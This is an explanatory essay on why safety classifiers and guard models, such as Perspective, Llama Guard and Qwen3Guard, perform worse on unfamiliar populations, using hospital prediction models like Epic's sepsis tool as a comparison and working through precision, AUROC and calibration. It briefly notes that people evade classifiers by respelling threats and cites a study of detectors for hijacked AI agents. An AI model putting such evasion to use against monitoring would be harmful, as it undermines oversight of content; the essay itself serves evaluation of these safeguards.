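# Why safety classifiers perform worse on populations unlike their training data

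## Safety classifiers, error rates and external validation

A safety classifier is a program that scores content for harm, so that the system using it can block, remove or hide the content, or send it to a person for review. Social media platforms run classifiers on posts, newspapers on reader comments, and companies that offer AI assistants on what users ask and what the assistant answers. The organisation that builds a classifier (the vendor) is often different from the one that runs it on its own users (the deployer). Vendors usually measure accuracy on data similar to their training data. Deployers then assume the figure holds for their own users, who may write in another language or dialect, or have different ideas about what counts as an insult.

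For most safety classifiers, people label thousands of messages as harmful or harmless under a written policy, and training adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier built this way never receives the policy itself. It infers the policy from whatever the messages labelled unsafe have in common, so it learns regularities in one body of text, labelled by one group of people. Some newer models take a written policy as an input alongside the content, but running them on everything is slow and expensive, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out what the larger model should examine.

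### What goes in, what comes out, what happens next

On Facebook, a model only predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate enforcement system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The system may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain. Less certain cases go into a queue for human reviewers, ranked by how fast the post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses the general form of this arrangement, in which the system settles cases above an upper cutoff or below a lower one and people review those in between. On Meta's platforms, people no longer review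 all of the in-between cases. Language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

Perspective is a toxicity-scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017 and will close on December 31, 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. A publisher sends it a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the service also scores attributes such as threat and profanity. Perspective sees only the text, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) stresses that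 the score takes no account of who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. The publisher chooses the cutoff and what happens to comments that exceed it. In the commenting software that Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents, the default cutoff is 0.8. A commenter who exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite, and if the new version still exceeds it, the comment waits for a moderator.

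A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, usually placed before or after an AI assistant. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces Qwen3Guard, which takes in a set of instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation so far. It labels the user's request or the assistant's reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and names a category such as self-harm. The deployer can then let the exchange continue or stop it. Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, so the deployer chooses between two cutoffs without seeing a numerical score. Other guard models do produce a score, including Llama Guard, which was built at Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score.

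### Counting the errors

In each of these systems, the threshold is the score above which the system acts. In an invented example, a deployer runs a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 messages that careful reviewers have labeled as harmful or not.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

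Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, 100 / 1,000, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, 45 / 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag, 20 / 100, or 20%. Researchers often report the complement of the miss rate, here 80%, as sensitivity or recall.

Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Here it is 80 / 125, or 64%. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both depend on the 45 harmless messages that were flagged. Those 45 messages make up 5% of all harmless messages and 36% of all flagged messages. Accuracy is less useful than any of these measures. The classifier gets 935 of the 1,000 messages right, but a program that flagged nothing would get 900 right.

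Platforms typically publish precision, partly because it takes little work to estimate. Reviewers only need to check a sample of the content the system acted on, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes. To estimate the miss rate, they have to search a random sample of all content, nearly all of which is harmless on a large platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision on Facebook at around 91% at the end of June 2026, and the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity there at 0.07% to 0.08%, but neither figure gives the miss rate.

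The precision figure also comes from inside the system it measures. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by Meta employees, proposes a check on it. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself reversed, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals, provided the reversals were right. If the system removed all 125 flagged messages and 15 people appealed and won, the deployer would know without any sampling that precision was at most 110 / 125, or 88%. The true figure in the table is lower, at 64%, because 45 of the messages were harmless and most of the people who wrote them never appealed.

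All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the system might flag 65 of the harmful messages and 18 of the harmless ones. The false-positive rate would fall to 2% and precision would rise to 78%, but the miss rate would rise to 35%, so a system can look fine when judged by only one of the two error rates. Meta made this kind of change in early 2025, when it raised the thresholds of its automated systems to cut wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between missing violations when enforcement is too narrow and removing innocent posts when it is too broad. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that this trade-off also affects fairness. People tend to study over-flagging of a dialect as a bias problem and missed harm in a language as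 a coverage problem, but lowering sensitivity to spare a dialect's speakers from wrongful flags also leaves them less protected from abuse.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful cases flagged against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves.

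The table gives only a range for AUROC. Its 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages make 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 pairs, the harmful message is above the threshold and the harmless one below, so the harmful one has the higher score. In 20 × 45 = 900 pairs, the harmless message has the higher score. The other 20,700 pairs have both messages on the same side of the threshold, so their order is unknown without the actual scores. AUROC therefore lies between 68,400 / 90,000 = 0.76 and 89,100 / 90,000 = 0.99. Counting half of the unknown pairs as correctly ordered gives 0.875, which is also the average of the sensitivity (80%) and the share of harmless messages let through (95%).

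Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the 125 flagged messages, 80 are harmful. If the scores of all 125 average 0.64, the classifier predicts 80 harmful messages, which matches the observed count. If they average 0.80, it predicts 100, so its scores are too high. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but no score then exceeds 0.5, so the system flags nothing and the miss rate rises from 20% to 100%.

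A Perspective score can look like a probability without being one. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, it would mean about a 31% chance in a comment section where one comment in ten is toxic, because odds of 4 to 1 at an even split become 4 to 9 when the starting odds are 1 to 9.

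### Internal and external validation

Any of these measures can come from internal or external validation. In internal validation, developers evaluate the model on data from the same source as the training data, typically a portion they held out. External validation means testing the finished model, unchanged, on people or content from a place, time or group not used to build it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by purpose. Internal validation checks reproducibility, which is whether the model learned something general about its source or merely fitted the quirks of its training sample. External validation checks transportability, which is whether the model's performance holds in a new setting.

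Llama Guard's main test was internal. Inan and colleagues took prompts from one existing collection, generated responses with one of Meta's own models, and had an in-house team label the pairs. They then randomly assigned three quarters of the 13,997 labelled items to training and one quarter to evaluation. A random quarter of a dataset has roughly the same languages, topics and labelling habits as the rest. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to calling the two parts of such a split independent, since both come from the same source. Inan and colleagues also tested the model on two public datasets assembled by other groups, which is a step toward external validation, though a given deployer's users may resemble neither.

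The overall error rate on a held-out sample cannot show that a classifier performs badly on a new population, because that population is either missing from the sample or too small to move the average much. Suppose that 18 of the 900 harmless messages in the table are in a dialect that is rare in the source, and that the classifier flags nine of them. The false-positive rate is then 50% for the dialect and about 4% for everything else (36 / 882), but still 5% overall. It would be about 5% again on another 1,000 messages from the same source. A deployer whose users all write in that dialect could see half of their harmless messages flagged. A finer breakdown of the held-out data would have exposed this if it included enough messages in the dialect to give a reliable rate, but no breakdown could have helped if the source contained none.

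A careful internal test may be nearly enough when a model will run on the same population that supplied its training data. *Targeted validation* argues this for a hospital that develops a model for its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation a snapshot of one setting at one time, so even a good result does not show that the model will work elsewhere or later. They reject the label "externally valid" altogether.

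### Four sources of trouble

Write X for the input and Y for its correct label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines dataset shift as any situation in which outside factors make the joint distribution of X and Y differ between training and testing. For a safety classifier in a new population, the trouble comes from four places:

1. The mix of cases changes, so that harmful messages make up a different share of the total (prior shift, a change in the distribution of Y) or hard cases become more or less common (a kind of covariate shift).
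2. The inputs look different, because people write in a language, dialect or script that the training data barely contained (covariate shift, a change in the distribution of X).
3. People disagree about what is harmful, so that a message with one label in the training data deserves another in the community where the classifier runs (concept shift, a change in the distribution of Y given X).
4. A fixed threshold falls at a different point of the score distribution, because the same score goes with a different chance of harm in the new group (miscalibration).

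The four overlap. A change in prevalence is enough to upset calibration, as the Perspective arithmetic showed. The textbook definition of covariate shift assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, but *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops that assumption, since some unmeasured factor may change both at once. Dialect is a plausible example, because the words are different and some familiar words also have different meanings. Distinguishing the four is still useful because they need different repairs. Recalibration, which adjusts scores or thresholds with local data, can correct a misplaced threshold, but it does not change the ranking, so it does little for a classifier that cannot tell abuse from banter.

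Hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of having a disease or dying are a useful comparison for safety classifiers. Researchers have long tested finished hospital models at new sites, and they have standard terms for what goes wrong there. It is also much easier to determine whether a patient died than whether a joke was hateful.

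## What happened when hospital prediction models were tested at new sites

Most hospital prediction models are never tested on patients outside the data used to develop them, and those that are usually perform worse. Tufts Medical Center in Boston keeps a registry of published models that predict cardiovascular outcomes, such as death after heart surgery. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) looked for later tests of the registry's 1,382 models and found none for 58% of them. Among the tests that allowed a comparison, AUROC was lower on the new patients than in development in 795 comparisons and the same or higher in 352.

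Wessler and colleagues measured each change as a share of the model's original margin above 0.5, the score for guessing. The median loss was 11%, as when a model falls from 0.77 to 0.74 and loses 0.03 of its 0.27 margin. In a quarter of the comparisons, the loss was at least 32%. Clinicians also rated how closely each new group of patients resembled the original one, based on where the patients came from, who was eligible, which treatments they received, the period and the length of follow-up. The median loss was 4% in closely related groups, 9% in related groups and 17% in distantly related ones.

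Good performance at one new site is weak evidence of good performance at the next. Researchers had tested one risk score for heart surgery, the Logistic EuroSCORE, 94 times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48, about the same as random guessing, to 0.90, which is very good. The ten most-tested models in the registry all had AUROCs that varied widely.

Results in intensive care were similar. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay et al., 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict when a patient will deteriorate. Only 84 of the models were tested at a hospital that had supplied no training data. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. For a model that starts at 0.85, a fall of 0.037 is about 11% of its advantage over random guessing, close to the Tufts median. In 5.5% of cases AUROC rose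 by more than 0.05, probably because the new patients were easier to classify.

That average may understate the problem, because developers who test a model elsewhere may have built it to generalise, and untested models could do worse. The tests also lack variety, since 70 of the 84 studies used one or both of two public American datasets, one of which comes from a single hospital. A model can also fail in practice even when its AUROC falls only slightly. Rockenschaub and colleagues point to a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making none at all on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

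### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2021, more than half of US hospitals and health systems used electronic record software from Epic Systems. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model ran inside Epic's electronic records and updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

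Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63. The following counts use an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
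| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 17% of those without it. Because sepsis was uncommon, only 12% of flagged patients had it. Staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would still have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The model's benefit was smaller than its 843 correct alerts suggest, because clinicians were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Epic defended the model by citing these 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many people, and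 that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses some false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

Epic and the Michigan team also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic used billing records to identify cases, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had in effect trained the model to find patients who would be billed for sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not think the company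 had made a mistake in its analysis.

So the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 reflects changes in hospital, label and timing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that shows how much timing alone can matter. The researchers took the scores that the model had already produced for about 77,000 adults during normal operations and varied only which scores they counted. AUROC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect a serious infection.

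The patients, the hospital and the model were the same in all three calculations. The researchers attribute the differences to some of the model's inputs, which reflect what clinicians already suspect. Once a doctor has ordered tests or started antibiotics, the record contains strong hints that the patient has sepsis, and a model that uses those hints will look accurate without giving the doctor new information. The 0.87 is higher than Epic's own range, so the whole gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's should not be attributed to a failure to transfer to new patients. Much of it may arise because Michigan tested the model on a harder and more useful task.

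The Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals even when one team measured it. A 2023 study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026). AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients developed sepsis, and 0.72 in the two where fewer than 5% did.

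Case mix is a likelier cause of the lower AUROC than prevalence itself, because AUROC compares a patient who has sepsis with one who does not, regardless of how common sepsis is. In a hospital full of very sick people, many patients without sepsis also have a fast heart rate and abnormal blood tests, so these signs are less useful for telling the two groups apart. The researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. Nine hospitals are too few to show whether sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses matters most, especially since the three are likely to occur together. The pattern also has exceptions. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60.

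### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues collected 22 external validations of Epic's models, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the results for the five models with more than one study.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in external validations | Range across validations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
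| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The sepsis row pools the two Michigan studies and the nine-hospital study, so it adds no new evidence. In the other rows, the deterioration model matched Epic's figure almost exactly on average, and the readmission model came close. But the deterioration model's AUROC was only 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients, so a hospital could still get much worse results than the average.

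The end-of-life model performed worse partly because of who was in the tests. Two of the three studies included only cancer patients, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. In the third, on people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States, it was 0.82. Ranking a frail patient above a healthy one is easier than ranking two people with advanced cancer. At a threshold score of 45, the model identified 63% of the deaths among patients with metastatic cancer and 23% of those among the older adults.

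According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. It added that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own data and that its own guidance also recommends local validation. The point about model generations is fair, although Wong and colleagues found in 2026 that the newer sepsis model's performance still varied widely between institutions. By recommending local validation, Epic also concedes the main point, that a hospital cannot rely on the vendor's figure without checking it.

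A model can have a good AUROC at a new site and still miss most of the patients it is meant to identify. Epic also offers a score for identifying patients at risk of opioid addiction or overdose. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems, none of whom had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of them received that diagnosis or had an overdose. The score's AUROC was 0.815, which the researchers call excellent. But it put only 2,665 people in the high-risk group, and 185 of them were among the 2,362. Its sensitivity was therefore 7.8% and its precision 6.9%.

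The score did help identify patients at higher risk. About 0.3% of all patients had one of the two outcomes, compared with 6.9% of those flagged, roughly 20 times the rate. But the threshold was so high that the score flagged only 0.4% of patients, and most patients who later had an outcome fell below it. The model also underestimated these patients' risk. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged many more people who would never have either outcome, and a clinic can't judge from AUROC alone whether that would be worthwhile.

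### Sepsis Watch

Some models perform about as well at new sites as they did where they were developed. Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on records from Duke's hospital in 2014 and 2015, and the hospital has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 in different tests at Duke, so there was no sign of a loss. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives more detail on each site.

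| Summa emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity at 20% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 76% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 71% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 61% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 27% |

The last column shows the sensitivity each site would get if the threshold were set so that one alert in five was correct. Green had the highest AUROC but by far the lowest sensitivity. Sepsis was so rare there that even a low false positive rate would produce far more false alerts than correct ones. A manager who compared the sites by AUROC would have expected the model to be most useful at Green. Results for Black and white patients were similar, with AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.918 at the largest site.

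This is a real success, and the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* notes that such successes are uncommon. But the test was more favourable than the one of Epic's model in Michigan. Valan and colleagues used the same definition of sepsis that Duke had used in development, so the label did not change between sites. That definition requires a blood culture order, so the model is partly predicting a doctor's decision to test, and Epic's model appeared to perform much better when its inputs could reflect doctors' suspicions. The Duke model's developers also helped run the test. In the Tufts registry, models lost less performance when their own developers reported the validation in the original article, but the difference was no longer statistically clear after Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

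The mix of patients also affects AUROC. Many people who visit an emergency department have a minor complaint and go home within hours, and a model can easily rank them below someone with a serious infection. The Michigan studies covered patients who were ill enough to be in hospital. The AUROCs of 0.92 in the first group and 0.63 in the second therefore don't show how the two models would compare on the same patients, and Valan and colleagues did not run Epic's model at Summa.

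### Why some models travel better than others

The best-supported explanation for the drop in performance is that the new population differs from the old one. Hundreds of comparisons in the Tufts registry support this, and models still lost more performance in distantly related groups after Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. But similarity is hard to judge in advance. Their ratings took clinical expertise and a lot of work, and differences that look small can matter a great deal. For example, a model built on everyone who arrives at an emergency department may do badly on the patients whom doctors then admit, even at the same hospital.

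Training on data from several places should also help, because the model is then less likely to depend on one hospital's practices, but it does not guarantee better performance. Epic trained its sepsis model on data from three health systems and Duke used data from one hospital, yet Duke's model has the better record. Valan and colleagues attribute that model's similar performance across racial groups to the diversity of Duke's patients, 30% of whom were Black. That is plausible, but they did not compare it with a version trained on a less diverse group.

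What the inputs measure may matter more. Body temperature means the same thing in North Carolina and Ohio, but whether a doctor orders a blood culture depends on local custom, staffing and how worried that doctor is. A model that relies on such orders can look accurate where doctors behave as they did in the training data and then fail where they behave differently. Michigan's timing result makes it reasonable to suspect that Epic's model has this problem. Confirming it would require comparing versions of the model with and without those inputs across several hospitals.

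Keeping the label the same probably helps too. Rockenschaub and colleagues expected death to be a cleaner outcome than complications such as sepsis, which someone has to infer from the record, but AUROC fell by about the same amount for both (average difference −0.003, interval −0.025 to 0.019). This seems to count against a benefit from consistent labels, but the study compared types of outcome and did not test what happens when the definition changes between development and validation, as it did with Epic's model.

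A fall in AUROC can also mean that the new patients are harder to tell apart, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Wessler and colleagues could not tell from published figures which explanation applied. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest a simple check: train a second model on the new hospital's own data. If the local model also performs poorly, the patients are hard to classify and no imported model is likely to do much better. If it performs well, the hospital's data contain useful patterns that the imported model does not capture.

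### How far the comparison with safety classifiers holds

Hospital models and safety classifiers differ most obviously in their labels, since a death is easier to establish than an insult. Sepsis and many other outcomes in the hospital studies also depend partly on definition, but the Michigan researchers could use recorded temperatures and blood tests to apply a different definition to the same patients. No such measurement can settle a dispute over an insult. When a classifier's labels differ from those of reviewers in a new community, the error rate alone does not show whether the classifier is wrong by the standard in its training data or the reviewers are applying a different standard.

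A second serious difference is that people try to evade safety classifiers. Someone who wants to post a threat can change the spelling until it gets through, while a patient has no reason to hide an infection. Hospital data also change in response to models, but not because anyone is trying to defeat them. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that Sepsis Watch may prompt doctors to treat patients who never develop sepsis, which changes the records that later versions learn from. Because of evasion, a good validation result probably goes out of date faster for a safety classifier than for a hospital model, especially for the miss rate. People who write harmless messages in an unfamiliar dialect are mostly not trying to evade the classifier, so the hospital evidence is a better guide to wrongful flags than to missed abuse.

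Safety classifiers and hospital models also have different inputs. Hospitals measure heart rate and blood pressure in much the same way, but a word can be an insult in one community and a greeting in another. The typical hospital loss, around a tenth of a model's advantage over random guessing, is therefore a poor estimate of what a classifier will lose in a new language or dialect, where the loss could easily be larger.

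The reason for testing hospital models locally also applies to safety classifiers. A vendor's figure describes performance on the vendor's data, and adaptation and disputed labels, if anything, make it a worse forecast for someone else's users. The EuroSCORE results are a reason not to rely on one successful deployment elsewhere, and the opioid score shows why AUROC shouldn't be accepted without the error rates at the threshold the system will actually use. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, producing scores but no alerts, while staff compare the scores with patient outcomes. A platform can do the same with a new classifier by scoring messages without acting on them and having reviewers label a random sample, including messages that scored low.

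That sample has to be random to avoid a problem much like the timing problem in Michigan. If a vendor tests its classifier on posts that users have reported or an older filter has caught, the classifier can score well by recognising the kinds of abuse that people and filters already catch. The test leaves out harmful posts that nobody reported, just as the more favourable sepsis result gave little weight to the hours before a doctor became suspicious.

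## How the share and kind of harmful cases change a classifier's precision

Reported posts contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does, so a classifier tested on them can look much better than it will be in use. Even if it catches the same share of harmful messages and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, its precision falls as harm becomes rarer.

### Precision when harm is rare

Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for prevalence. Among *N* messages, *pN* are harmful, and the system flags *s* × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and the system flags *f* × (1 − *p*)*N* of those. Precision is the harmful share of all flagged messages, so *N* cancels out:

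precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies the formula to a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, running on 10,000 messages.

| Prevalence | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 0.7% | 70 | 63 | 497 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

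The first row resembles many research test sets, and the third resembles Twitter on an ordinary day. As harm gets rarer, the number of correct flags falls, while the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly all the messages were already harmless. Siblini et al. (2019) make the same point in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* by deleting a random half of the harmful cases from a test set, which lowers precision but leaves sensitivity and the false-positive rate unchanged.

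When harmful messages are rare, a classifier needs a very low false-positive rate to be precise. To regain 89% precision at a prevalence of 0.7%, this classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.08%, or one wrongful flag for every 1,200 harmless messages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of an impersonation detector that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs one in 1,000 legitimate interactions. If one in 1,000 interactions is an attack, its precision is only 47.4%.

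AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on prevalence. F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, varies with prevalence, as Williams (2020) shows in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. For the classifier in the table, F1 falls from 0.89 at a prevalence of 30% to 0.20 at 0.7%.

Developers often compare guard models by F1. *Exstill* (2026), a developer's own paper, reports results for six of them on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks. On English prompts, five of the six scored between 86 and 90 out of 100. These scores depend on the benchmarks' mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A company whose customers rarely ask for anything harmful would get a much lower F1 from the same model, even if the model's false positive and false negative rates stayed the same.

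### Case mix

The formula assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new population. They often change, because harmless messages are harder to tell from abuse in some populations than in others.

Suppose that 10% of the harmless comments on a news site are banter between friends who insult each other for fun. A classifier flags 41% of this banter and 1% of other harmless comments, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. On a gaming forum where half of the harmless messages are banter, the same classifier has a false-positive rate of 21%. If both sites define harm the same way, 10% of messages are harmful on each, and sensitivity is 90% on both, precision is 67% on the news site and 32% on the forum. AUROC, estimated from this one threshold, also falls from 0.925 to 0.845.

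*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures how the kind of harmless cases changes the precision of programs that detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. With prevalence fixed at 2%, one detector had a precision of 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks, or about 8 and 25 false alerts for each correct one. On a mixture of the two kinds, its precision was 7.6%, even though its AUROC of 0.879 looks respectable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.95 among less urgent emergency patients and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care.

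*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis. In a typical diagnosis, the disease causes the signs that the model uses. If only the share of sick patients changes, the signs remain as common as before among both sick and healthy patients, so the model's discrimination holds but its calibration fails. In a typical prognosis, the patient's features help cause the outcome. If the mix of features changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its discrimination can change.

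The precision formula assumes that both error rates stay fixed when the share of harmful cases changes. In content moderation, the error rates seem at least as likely to change too, because people decide on the label by reading the text, and communities differ in how much borderline text they produce. A deployer who combines the local prevalence with the vendor's error rates could therefore still get precision badly wrong.

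The kinds of cases in a test can also make it harder than real use. The Russian development data for the guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. A false-positive rate measured on such pairs is probably higher than the rate in ordinary traffic, where most requests have nothing to do with drugs. A high share of harmful cases in a test set inflates precision, but some of these test sets also include difficult harmless cases, which partly offset this.

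### Why test sets contain so much harm

Researchers who label random posts spend most of their money on harmless ones. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found that about 0.16% (roughly 48) were hateful. Of the 1,607 tweets they picked using lists of hateful words and of frequently targeted groups, 33% were hateful. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that builders can inflate the share of hateful tweets in a dataset by labelling only tweets that contain strong hate words.

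Keyword searches also change which kinds of hate the test includes. In the Nigerian keyword sample, 92.5% of the hateful tweets contained at least one search term, compared with about 6% in the random sample. A classifier could do well on the keyword sample by recognising a short list of words, yet miss nearly all the hateful tweets in the random sample.

The best Nigerian model's average precision was 83% to 90% on the curated samples and 34% on the random one. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence, which is only 0.16% for hateful tweets. A score of 34% is therefore far better than chance, but still much too low for automatic removal.

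### HateDay

For *HateDay*, the broadest test of this kind, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. They dropped retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for 240,000 in all. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked someone for belonging to a group, including a political one, and as offensive if it was only insulting or profane.

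On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The researchers then tested popular open-source classifiers, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also tested them on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short functional tests designed to probe known weaknesses.

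Average precision across all the models was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The HateCheck figure is the least informative. Even the weakest model scored 65.9% there, probably because most of the cases are hateful.

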